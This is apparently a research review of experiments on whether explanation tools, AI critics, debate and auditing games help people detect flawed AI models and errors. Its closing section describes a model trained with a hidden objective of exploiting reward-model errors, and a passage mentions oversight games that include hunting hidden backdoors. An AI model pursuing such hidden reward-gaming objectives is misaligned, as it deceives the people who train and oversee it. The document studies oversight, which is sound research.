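An equivalence test can show that a tool's effect is too small to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest uplift worth having. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this depends on the context and on how people will use the result. A company might choose 10 points because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the time reviewers spend reading the critic's comments. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting the test's limits in advance, so that researchers can't choose them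 to fit their data.

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the data rule out an uplift of 10 points or more and one for whether they rule out a harm of 10 points or more. If both are ruled out at the 5 percent level, the tool's average effect counts as practically equivalent to zero. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −10 and 10 points. A buyer who only wants to know whether the uplift reaches 10 points needs to check only the upper end of the interval.

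Suppose a study measures an uplift of 3 points. The table shows what the researchers could conclude with the earlier values for τ, σp and σe.

| People per group | Flaws | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | −21 to 27 points | Inconclusive |
| 50 | 25 | −6 to 12 points | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 60 | −2 to 8 points | No effect as large as 10 points |

None of these results is statistically significant, but only the last is evidence that the tool isn't worth having. Showing that a tool doesn't help can take a larger study than showing that it does. If the true average effect were zero, the study with 50 people per group and 25 flaws would establish equivalence only about one time in six, while the largest study would do so about nine times in ten. A very large study could also find an uplift of 2 points that is statistically significant but too small to matter.

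The intervals include negative values because a tool can make people worse at finding flaws. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies an improvement.

Some researchers reject this statistical approach for uplift studies. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a trial run of a laboratory protocol and concludes that such studies should aim for a rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But a company choosing whether to give its reviewers an AI critic has to make a yes-or-no decision, and it can't learn from a description how many more bugs they will catch. Still, a team that can recruit only a dozen experts may learn more from careful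 observation than from a significance test that is almost certain to be inconclusive.

Small studies should at least be clear about their limits. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI gives people dangerous chemical or biological abilities, recommends stating what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have enough statistical power to show. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) does this well. It found no benefit from ChatGPT, but warns that its classes were too small to detect a slight benefit, and it ran the study twice to see whether the same pattern appeared.

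Small studies can also contribute to a later combined analysis if they report their estimates and intervals. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five had significant results, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent.

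## Do explanation tools help people spot flawed models?

Explanation tools have helped people spot flawed models in some experiments, made no clear difference in others, and occasionally made people worse at it. They have helped most when the flaw was easy to see and participants already had some idea of what to look for. Most of these experiments used small models from before 2023, and there is much less evidence about language models.

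### Rating dog-breed classifiers

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. More than 80 percent reported some experience with machine learning. The participants looked at pictures of four dog breeds at a time, each with the classifier's answer and a heat map. They rated how ready the classifier was for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

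The researchers used three heat map methods. Gradient marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the classifier's score. SmoothGrad averages the Gradient maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a series of images that runs from solid black to the actual picture. The table gives the median rating, with the average in brackets.

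| Heat map | Sound classifier | Classifier relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 (3.88) | 2 (2.35) |
| SmoothGrad | 4 (3.77) | 2 (1.98) |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 (2.81) | 3 (3.05) |

On average, people rated the flawed classifier at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one with Gradient or SmoothGrad, but slightly higher than the sound one with Integrated Gradients.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from heat maps and judged mainly by the predicted labels. This conclusion fits the flaws that made the breed names obviously wrong. It fits less well for the model that relied on backgrounds, because most participants said its heat map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. But their ratings varied widely, and some would still have sold the classifier.

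The study had no group without heat maps, so we can't tell how much any of the heat maps helped. The flawed classifier's pictures showed every Newfoundland on sand dunes and every boxer in an empty room, so participants could have become suspicious just by looking at the pictures. The poor result with Integrated Gradients suggests that the pictures alone weren't enough, and that the choice of heat map matters.

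### Knowing what to look for

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues filled this gap. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, either with the classifier's answers alone or with one of three explanation tools as well:

- SmoothGrad heat maps.
- Concept scores from a method called TCAV. The user chooses a concept, such as "hospital tag", and supplies example pictures of it. TCAV then estimates how strongly one of the model's classes depends on that concept.
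- A ranking of the training pictures that most influenced the model's answer.

The researchers also told a random group of participants which spurious signals might be present. The table shows the median ratings.

| | Uninformed: sound model | Uninformed: flawed model | Informed: sound model | Informed: flawed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
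| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no tool worked for uninformed participants, because no tool brought the flawed model's median rating below 3, the middle of the scale. This is a demanding standard, since uninformed participants did rate the flawed model significantly lower with any of the tools than without one. With heat maps or concept scores, they also rated it a point lower than the sound model, while participants without explanations rated the two models the same.

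Among informed participants, only those with concept scores clearly rejected the flawed model, and only when the signal was visible. They also rated the sound model one point lower than uninformed participants with the same tool. The gap between the two models was one point in both groups, so the hint may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Informed participants without explanations rated the flawed model above the sound one.

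The heat maps may have been part of the problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that coloured only the planted signal, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. For dog pictures with a hospital tag, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was using it. When the signal was a blurred background, the flawed model's maps scored only 0.30, so they mostly failed to highlight it.

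Concept scores and training pictures have a different limitation, because the user has to choose what to test. Someone who doesn't suspect the hospital tag won't ask for its concept score. They may also never look up which training pictures most influenced the model's answer for a tagged image, so they wouldn't see that those pictures have tags too.

### When explanations made people worse

Seeing how a model works can make people less likely to correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple model, which added up amounts for features such as floor space and the number of bathrooms. Some saw this formula and others saw only the price it produced, which was the same for both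 groups.

In the first experiment, people saw ten ordinary flats and then two odd ones. One of the odd flats had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this flat much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected seeing the formula to make the error easier to notice.

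This happened even though the simplest formula, with only two features, helped people understand the model. Their guesses of its predictions for ordinary flats were off by $132,000 on average, compared with $206,000 to $261,000 in the other groups.

A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the unusual flats. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that pointed out the unusual combination of features. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who didn't see it, but they did equally well when they also saw the message. The message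 also helped people correct the model's mistakes in general, more than seeing the formula did.

These experiments had plenty of participants but tested very few model flaws. All the odd flats had too many bathrooms for their size, and in the first experiment the less extreme flat, with two bathrooms, produced no significant difference in how closely people followed the model. We can't tell whether a visible formula would also hide other kinds of mistake. It might expose some, such as adding to a flat's price for being far from the subway.

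*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) also found that heat maps made people worse at identifying the wrong label a classifier had chosen. Online workers saw a photograph and its correct label, and knew that a classifier had mislabelled it. They had to pick the classifier's wrong answer from five options. In the first experiment, they were right 73 percent of the time with heat maps and 81 percent without. In the second, which used new photographs and kept the two groups of workers separate, the figures were 63 and 73 percent.

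The losses were largest when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things or had erred because of the surroundings, for instance by labeling a photograph of a bathroom "shower curtain" when it didn't contain one. In the second experiment, accuracy on mistakes caused by surroundings fell from 59 to 41 percent. This result is discouraging for using heat maps to find spurious correlations, but it comes from only 18 photographs.

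The task may have put heat maps at a disadvantage. Shen and Huang drew the other four options at random from about 1,000 labels, so the classifier's wrong answer was often the only one that resembled anything in the photograph. People could do well by ignoring the maps, and each person with maps had five to look at. Shen and Huang also told everyone that the classifier was wrong, so their experiments measured whether people understood a known mistake, not whether they could detect one.

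### Highlighted words and written explanations

For text, the equivalent of a heat map highlights the words that mattered most to the model. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested this with 480 online workers. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and estimated what share of an earlier group of readers had called each comment toxic, choosing from four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their model got wrong, so people couldn't do well just by agreeing with it. The model chose the right range only 37.5 percent of the time.

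| | Right range | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlights to the prediction made almost no difference to people's accuracy. The researchers had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of five points, so a large benefit is unlikely, at least for comments like these. When the model was wrong, seeing its prediction made people less accurate, and adding highlights didn't prevent this.

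The highlights alone changed the kind of mistakes people made. If we treat toxic comments as the flawed items, d′ was 1.51 without help and 1.49 with highlights, while c rose from 0.16 to 0.37. People were no better or worse at telling toxic comments from harmless ones, but they needed more evidence before calling one toxic. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest. The model also tended to highlight nothing in comments it classified as harmless, so when it missed an insult, there was usually no highlight to make the reader look again.

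Seeing a prediction slowed people down by nearly two seconds per comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, but the highlights removed this delay.

Explanations written in sentences did better in *BiasX* (2023), a study of content moderation with more than 450 participants. The tool described a post's implied prejudice instead of highlighting words, which helped moderators recognise subtly toxic posts. Highlighting can't do this well, because a veiled insult may contain no offensive word. But when the model missed the implied prejudice, its explanation was unhelpful or even made people's judgments worse. Like the Wikipedia experiment, this study tested whether people could judge a text, which is easier than judging a whole model.

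### Tools that exposed a planted flaw

The study of Peekies and Stretchies by Sixt and colleagues is one of the few to give a partly positive result against a strong baseline. The researchers recruited 240 people for the main experiment and kept 192. Everyone judged which of five attributes mattered to the model. The baseline group used the grid of pictures sorted by the model's confidence. A second group saw counterfactuals, which are pictures altered to change the model's answer. Each row showed an animal altered gradually so that the model's judgment moved from Peeky to Stretchy. The third group saw concepts found by a program, highlighted in sample pictures.

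The table gives the share of each group that called an attribute relevant.

| Attribute | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Automatic concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background colour (irrelevant) | 4% | 21% | 81% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 30% | 29% | 68% |

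Counterfactuals helped people find the harder-to-see colour correlation, but also led more of them to wrongly conclude that the model used the background. Averaged over the attributes, the hit rate rose from 79 to 91 percent and the false alarm rate from 17 to 25 percent. Sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, from about 1.8 to 2.0, and the response criterion (c) fell by more, from about 0.1 to −0.3. Total scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

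The false alarms occurred because the method for drawing counterfactuals slightly changed the background along with everything else. Twenty-one people noticed, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered. Developers could fix this by making counterfactuals that leave irrelevant attributes unchanged.

The automatic concepts did worse than guessing, partly because they often highlighted the whole animal. TCAV also uses concepts, but it was the most successful tool in the 2022 dog-breed study. TCAV gives a score for a concept that the user has named, whereas people using automatic concepts had to work out what each one was.

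Casper and colleagues, who planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, also tested tools that synthesise pictures to show what triggers a particular answer. Participants looked at the pictures for a trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best tool they were right about half the time, compared with one time in eight by guessing. Guessing is a fair baseline because someone without the pictures could only guess. This is evidence that such tools can reveal a planted flaw, but picking "fork" from a list is much easier than recognising a fork in a distorted picture without any options.

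### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much participants knew in advance. Participants given the list of triggers or the five named attributes knew what to consider, and those given the message about odd flats knew where to look. The uninformed testers in the 2022 dog-breed study had no such help, and their ratings changed much less. In discussing earlier research, Adebayo and colleagues observe that explanations often reveal signals people already suspect but seem to work less well for unexpected ones. The husky study is a partial exception because nobody mentioned snow to the students, although the classifier's mistakes hinted at it.

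The type of flaw also matters. Heat maps show which parts of an image a model relies on, so they suit flaws tied to a specific part of the image. They helped factory workers find defects on circuit boards, and people could use them to learn that a classifier was relying on the background in pictures of huskies and wolves. They are poorly suited to showing that a model relies on a faint blur or an animal's colour.

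The studies also gave people different tasks. Good heat maps helped people predict the husky classifier's answers, while Shen and Huang's participants did worse at guessing those of another classifier. People in the husky task studied several pictures from one classifier with a single strong bias, so they could find a rule and apply it to new pictures. Shen and Huang's participants had to explain isolated mistakes by a classifier with about 1,000 possible answers.

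Ratings of whether a model is ready for use are also hard to interpret. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit to deploy even when they knew it was biased. A middling rating in the dog-breed studies could therefore come from someone who missed the model's reliance on backgrounds or from someone who noticed it and didn't mind. Studies that collect only these ratings may underestimate how many flaws people find, but the ratings still matter because a flaw that a tester notices but tolerates will reach customers.

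Finally, the comparison group affects how good a tool looks. The counterfactuals were compared with a grid of 50 well-organised pictures, and might have seemed much more useful next to a handful of random ones. The model's accuracy also matters. Carton and colleagues point out that when a model is more accurate than its users, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the model. Their own model was less accurate than unaided people, which ruled this out and made their test a better guide to whether explanations help people catch mistakes.

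### What newer studies add for language models

An explanation from a language model is usually more text, such as the steps it gives for reaching an answer. A reader can check each step without knowing how the model works internally, which isn't possible with a heat map. But the text may repeat the error it is supposed to reveal, or may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes a system meant to make a model's reasoning text easier to check. The system divides a solution to a maths problem into self-contained steps and labels their parts, for example as a goal, a premise or a partial result. Users can click on a part to see what it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can correct that step, and the model continues from there, keeping the correct steps before it. Participants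 rated this format as significantly more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning text, but the ratings don't show that it helped them catch more mistakes.

Recent studies that counted errors give mixed results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found that explanations helped people judge answers to problems they couldn't solve themselves. Kaufman and colleagues found that incomplete explanations made programmers more confident but no more accurate. The gap between the checklist and the flowchart in the early experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that how a tool presents information may matter as much as whether it explains anything.

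These studies all concern errors in individual answers. To repeat the dog-breed experiments with language models, researchers would have to give people a sound model and one with a hidden behaviour, with and without an explanation tool, and see whether the tool helped them tell which was which. AuditBench has suitable flawed models, but its investigator was an AI agent rather than a person.

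## Do AI critics help reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers with an AI critic often find more errors than reviewers without one. But they may still do worse than the critic alone, and when the critic is wrong, they may do worse than they would have without its comments.

### Person, AI and team

To detect all of this, researchers need to know how well the person does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the person does with the AI. In an invented example, a reviewer and an AI critic each check 100 programs for bugs, and the critic judges 85 correctly.

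| Correct verdicts | Where the critic is right (85 programs) | Where the critic is wrong (15 programs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| Critic alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Reviewer with critic | 72 | 6 | 78 |

With the critic's help, the reviewer judges eight more programs correctly than without it, but seven fewer than the critic does alone. The reviewer corrects six of the critic's 15 mistakes but rejects 13 of its correct verdicts. Without the critic, the same reviewer would have been right about eight of those 15 programs, so the critic makes the reviewer slightly worse in the cases where a human check matters most.

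The gain of eight is the relevant result for a company that must have a person approve every program, but a company that is free to use the critic alone would lower its accuracy by adding the reviewer.

A reviewer working with an AI critic is more accurate than the critic alone only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose the reviewer corrects 40 percent of the critic's mistakes. If the critic is right 85 percent of the time, the reviewer improves on it only by rejecting fewer than about 7 percent of its correct verdicts. That limit falls to about 2 percent if the critic is right 95 percent of the time.

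*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

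### Critiques of summaries and code

The best-known tests of AI critics used language models that are now obsolete. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries of short texts. Paid workers then looked for flaws in summaries written by models, by people, and by people trying to mislead the reader. Workers who saw the critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. In the misleading summaries, they also found the intended flaws 50 percent more often.

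Most of the flaws that assisted workers reported came directly from the model. For every ten flaws that unassisted workers found, assisted workers reported about 15, with about ten from the model and five from their own reading. The critiques seem to have partly replaced the workers' own search, which is a problem if the model tends to overlook certain flaws. A count of flaws also doesn't show how often workers complained about good summaries.

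For the CriticGPT study two years later, McAleese and colleagues hired contractors with a median of five years of Python experience. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. In the team condition, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept these unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Other contractors rated the finished reviews.

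| | Bugs caught | Preferred to a contractor's unaided review | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | – | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | 63% of the time | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | 60% of the time | In between |

The preference figures are for bugs that contractors had caught in their ordinary work. For bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose, raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to their shorter reviews, but also to the difficulty of some bugs and the contractors' unfamiliarity with particular code libraries. They think some people could certainly outperform the models.

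Critics that made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance by choosing longer or shorter critiques. Adding a contractor gave a better balance than the critic alone achieved at any setting, because contractors deleted many false claims while keeping most of the real bugs. This was the clearest benefit of pairing contractors with CriticGPT in the study, since the pairs caught no more bugs than CriticGPT alone.

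However, the ratings were for written reviews, and the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. A contractor who submitted the form without reading it would have received credit for every bug CriticGPT had caught. The higher scores therefore show that the team's reviews identified more real bugs, but not that the contractors noticed or understood them. The contractors also didn't have to decide whether the code was fit to use, so the scores don't give their hit and false alarm rates.

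McAleese and colleagues tested whether critiques improved reviewers' verdicts in a smaller experiment with an early critic. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed all the tests, without running any code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs with only one attempt at each critique, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such hard problems.

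Another result is weak evidence that critiques change reviewers' verdicts, because it compares different sets of answers. Contractors who saw CriticGPT's critiques found problems in 24 percent of the supposedly flawless answers it had flagged. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers in general. The critiques may have helped people see problems, or CriticGPT may just have flagged the worst answers. Giving a second group the same flagged answers without the critiques would have separated these effects.

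### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In an experiment at Anthropic, people working with an AI model did better on multiple-choice questions than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had participants answer the questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question.

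| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Participants often looked for ways to check the model's claims. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it. For the exam questions, some asked about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the answers contradicted each other.

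The figures for people come from just four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task because they had scored 84 and 89 percent without help, better than the model. Excluding them fits the aim of studying people who know less than the AI, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants' average confidence on the exam questions also rose from 54 to 80 percent, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

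Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam results and found that participants were less likely to answer correctly when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Harder questions could have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning the model was useless. The researchers suggest that people may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If so, the benefit will shrink as models learn the things that people still know better.

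In one study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each person answered four two-option questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5, a model now long superseded. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, which was significantly below the model's 75 percent.

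According to the paper's figures, when the model's original answer was wrong, participants ended up with the right one in 72 of 192 cases (38 percent), which is worse than guessing. When the model was right, they must have rejected its answer in about 100 of 576 cases, so they introduced more mistakes than they corrected. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participants didn't have to catch the error themselves.

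Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading the arguments made them more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy (73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the other half).

The second study gave participants much more time, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. Participants with the lists scored 73 percent, and those without them scored 74 percent. That difference has a margin of error of about two points, so the lists are unlikely to have helped much with these questions. Legal, medical and Lojban experts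 judged that only about 40 percent of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and people who confirm those may then trust the conclusion.

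Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored about 90 percent, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored below 60 percent. The group was too small and varied to show that GPT-4's answers were useless, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. But its results do show that the main experiment should have included a comparison with people working without AI. The experiment only tested whether the lists helped people who had already seen an AI's answer, so it couldn't show whether they would have done better without AI.

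### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped people judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

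The fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for a majority vote among several. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the fact-checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

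The researchers then tried nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people. The table shows how several of them compared with no help on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| What people saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
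| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. With them, people were right 79 percent of the time instead of 71 when the fact-checker was right, and 64 percent instead of 62 when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when it was right, but also led people to accept more of its mistakes. Warnings that the information could be misleading didn't prevent this. Quotations can be useful even when the fact-checker draws the wrong conclusion from them, but its reasoning leads people towards that conclusion.

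When a majority of people with search results and quotations judged the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. This was significantly better than the 89.3 percent with unaided people, but many participants had already practised the task in earlier experiments. In a later round, practice alone raised the accuracy of unaided individuals from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and unaided people combined with the fact-checker reached 90.3 percent. By then the quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full output with confidence scores made people less accurate. Some of the original two-point gain may therefore have come from practice. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, which may make the combined figures slightly too high.

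### Judging a debate between two AIs

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Each debater is meant to expose the other's false claims, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They could question the AIs, which were both versions of GPT-4o, over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with a debate, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with a single adviser. Debate led the single adviser by 15 points among people with mainstream views and by about five among sceptics, though the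 difference among sceptics was not significant.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and the topics were obscure scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate (p = 0.028), but it stayed at about 50 percent with a single adviser.

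Debate clearly moved people toward the right answer, but it left them only slightly more accurate than chance. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which could easily happen by guessing. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3 percent accuracy. Letting the judges discuss the debate before voting did not improve their accuracy.

These results look weaker when debate is also compared with accepting an AI's answer outright. Five other AI models, which Carro and colleagues consider less capable than the debaters, answered the same kind of question correctly 85 to 93 percent of the time before seeing any debate. Someone who accepted one of their answers would have done much better than the human judges. This doesn't make debate pointless, because it is meant for cases where nobody can safely accept the AI's answer. But comparing debate with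 a single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak test, since real assistants are usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than with a modern AI that argued for the answer it favoured.

The effect of debate also depends on the judge. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one of those five models, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, but the drop was not quite significant. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method that helps people will help an AI judge, or the reverse.

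Access to evidence also seems to matter. Carro and colleagues cite earlier studies in which short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories when the arguments gave only limited access to the text. But debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could quote from a story that the judge couldn't see. The opposing arguments in the DeepMind experiment had no clear effect. They contained about twice as much text as any other form of help, so people may have stopped reading.

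### Why some critics help and others mislead

The first reason is the gap in skill between the person and the AI. Bowman's participants got 57 percent of the four-option exam questions right alone, so they clearly had some knowledge to bring. Recchia's participants scored only slightly above chance on two-option questions, so they had little to contribute when the model was wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues on four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger.

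People can still help in some cases even when an AI is better on average. DeepMind's fact-checker was better than people overall but worse on the sentences where it was unsure. Leaving only those sentences to people works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, because people will never see the mistakes it makes with full confidence.

A critic is also more useful when a reviewer can check its claims. Saunders and colleagues based their work on the assumption that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. For example, a programmer can test the claim that a function fails on an empty list by running it on one. If the claim is only that the design seems unreliable, the programmer has to trust it or repeat the whole review. The contractors who judged the competition programs couldn't run them, which made both the code and the critic's claims harder to check.

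The same principle seems to work outside the review of AI output. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for finding defects in debt collection cases, which average about 55 pages. It suggests whether each legal requirement is met and highlights the supporting passage or table in the original file. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6 percent more accurate and 26 percent faster than those without it. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62 percent. The study compared the assistant with unaided review, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the highlighting. But the results make it plausible that a critic helps most when evidence takes a long time to find and little time to check.

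Reviewers who can't check a critic's claim can end up accepting a false one. In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued for a false answer to people who had started with the correct one, about half of them switched. Reviewers may also miss flaws that the critic leaves out. Researchers can measure both effects by reporting results separately for items where the critic was right, where it made a false claim and where it missed the flaw.

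One way to limit the spread of errors is to have people judge before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of combining human and AI judgments, using ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree.

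People who received advice were poor at telling when to take it. When the AI disagreed with their first judgement, they switched 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. Counting a switch to correct advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm gives a d′ of only about 0.4. The independent method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

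But when the AI was wrong, the independent method was about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with advice. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI and rejected its wrong answers only 47 percent of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. It may suit a clinic that wants as many correct diagnoses as possible, but not a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

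## What do auditing games show, and can AI agents replace human auditors?

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The game is a planted-flaw study in which the participants are experts and each item is a whole model. The auditors often examine real models for a living, and they can usually choose their own methods. But a game can take hundreds of hours of expert work, so many games have only a few auditors and models.

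### Four teams and one flawed model

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model since superseded. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are AIs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic had made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. The audited model exploited these errors, for example by putting chocolate in sushi. It also exploited errors that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had a general objective and not just a collection of habits.

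The teams began with an open-ended investigation. They then learned one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data found the few documents that described the errors, and all three succeeded. The fourth team had no training data and failed.

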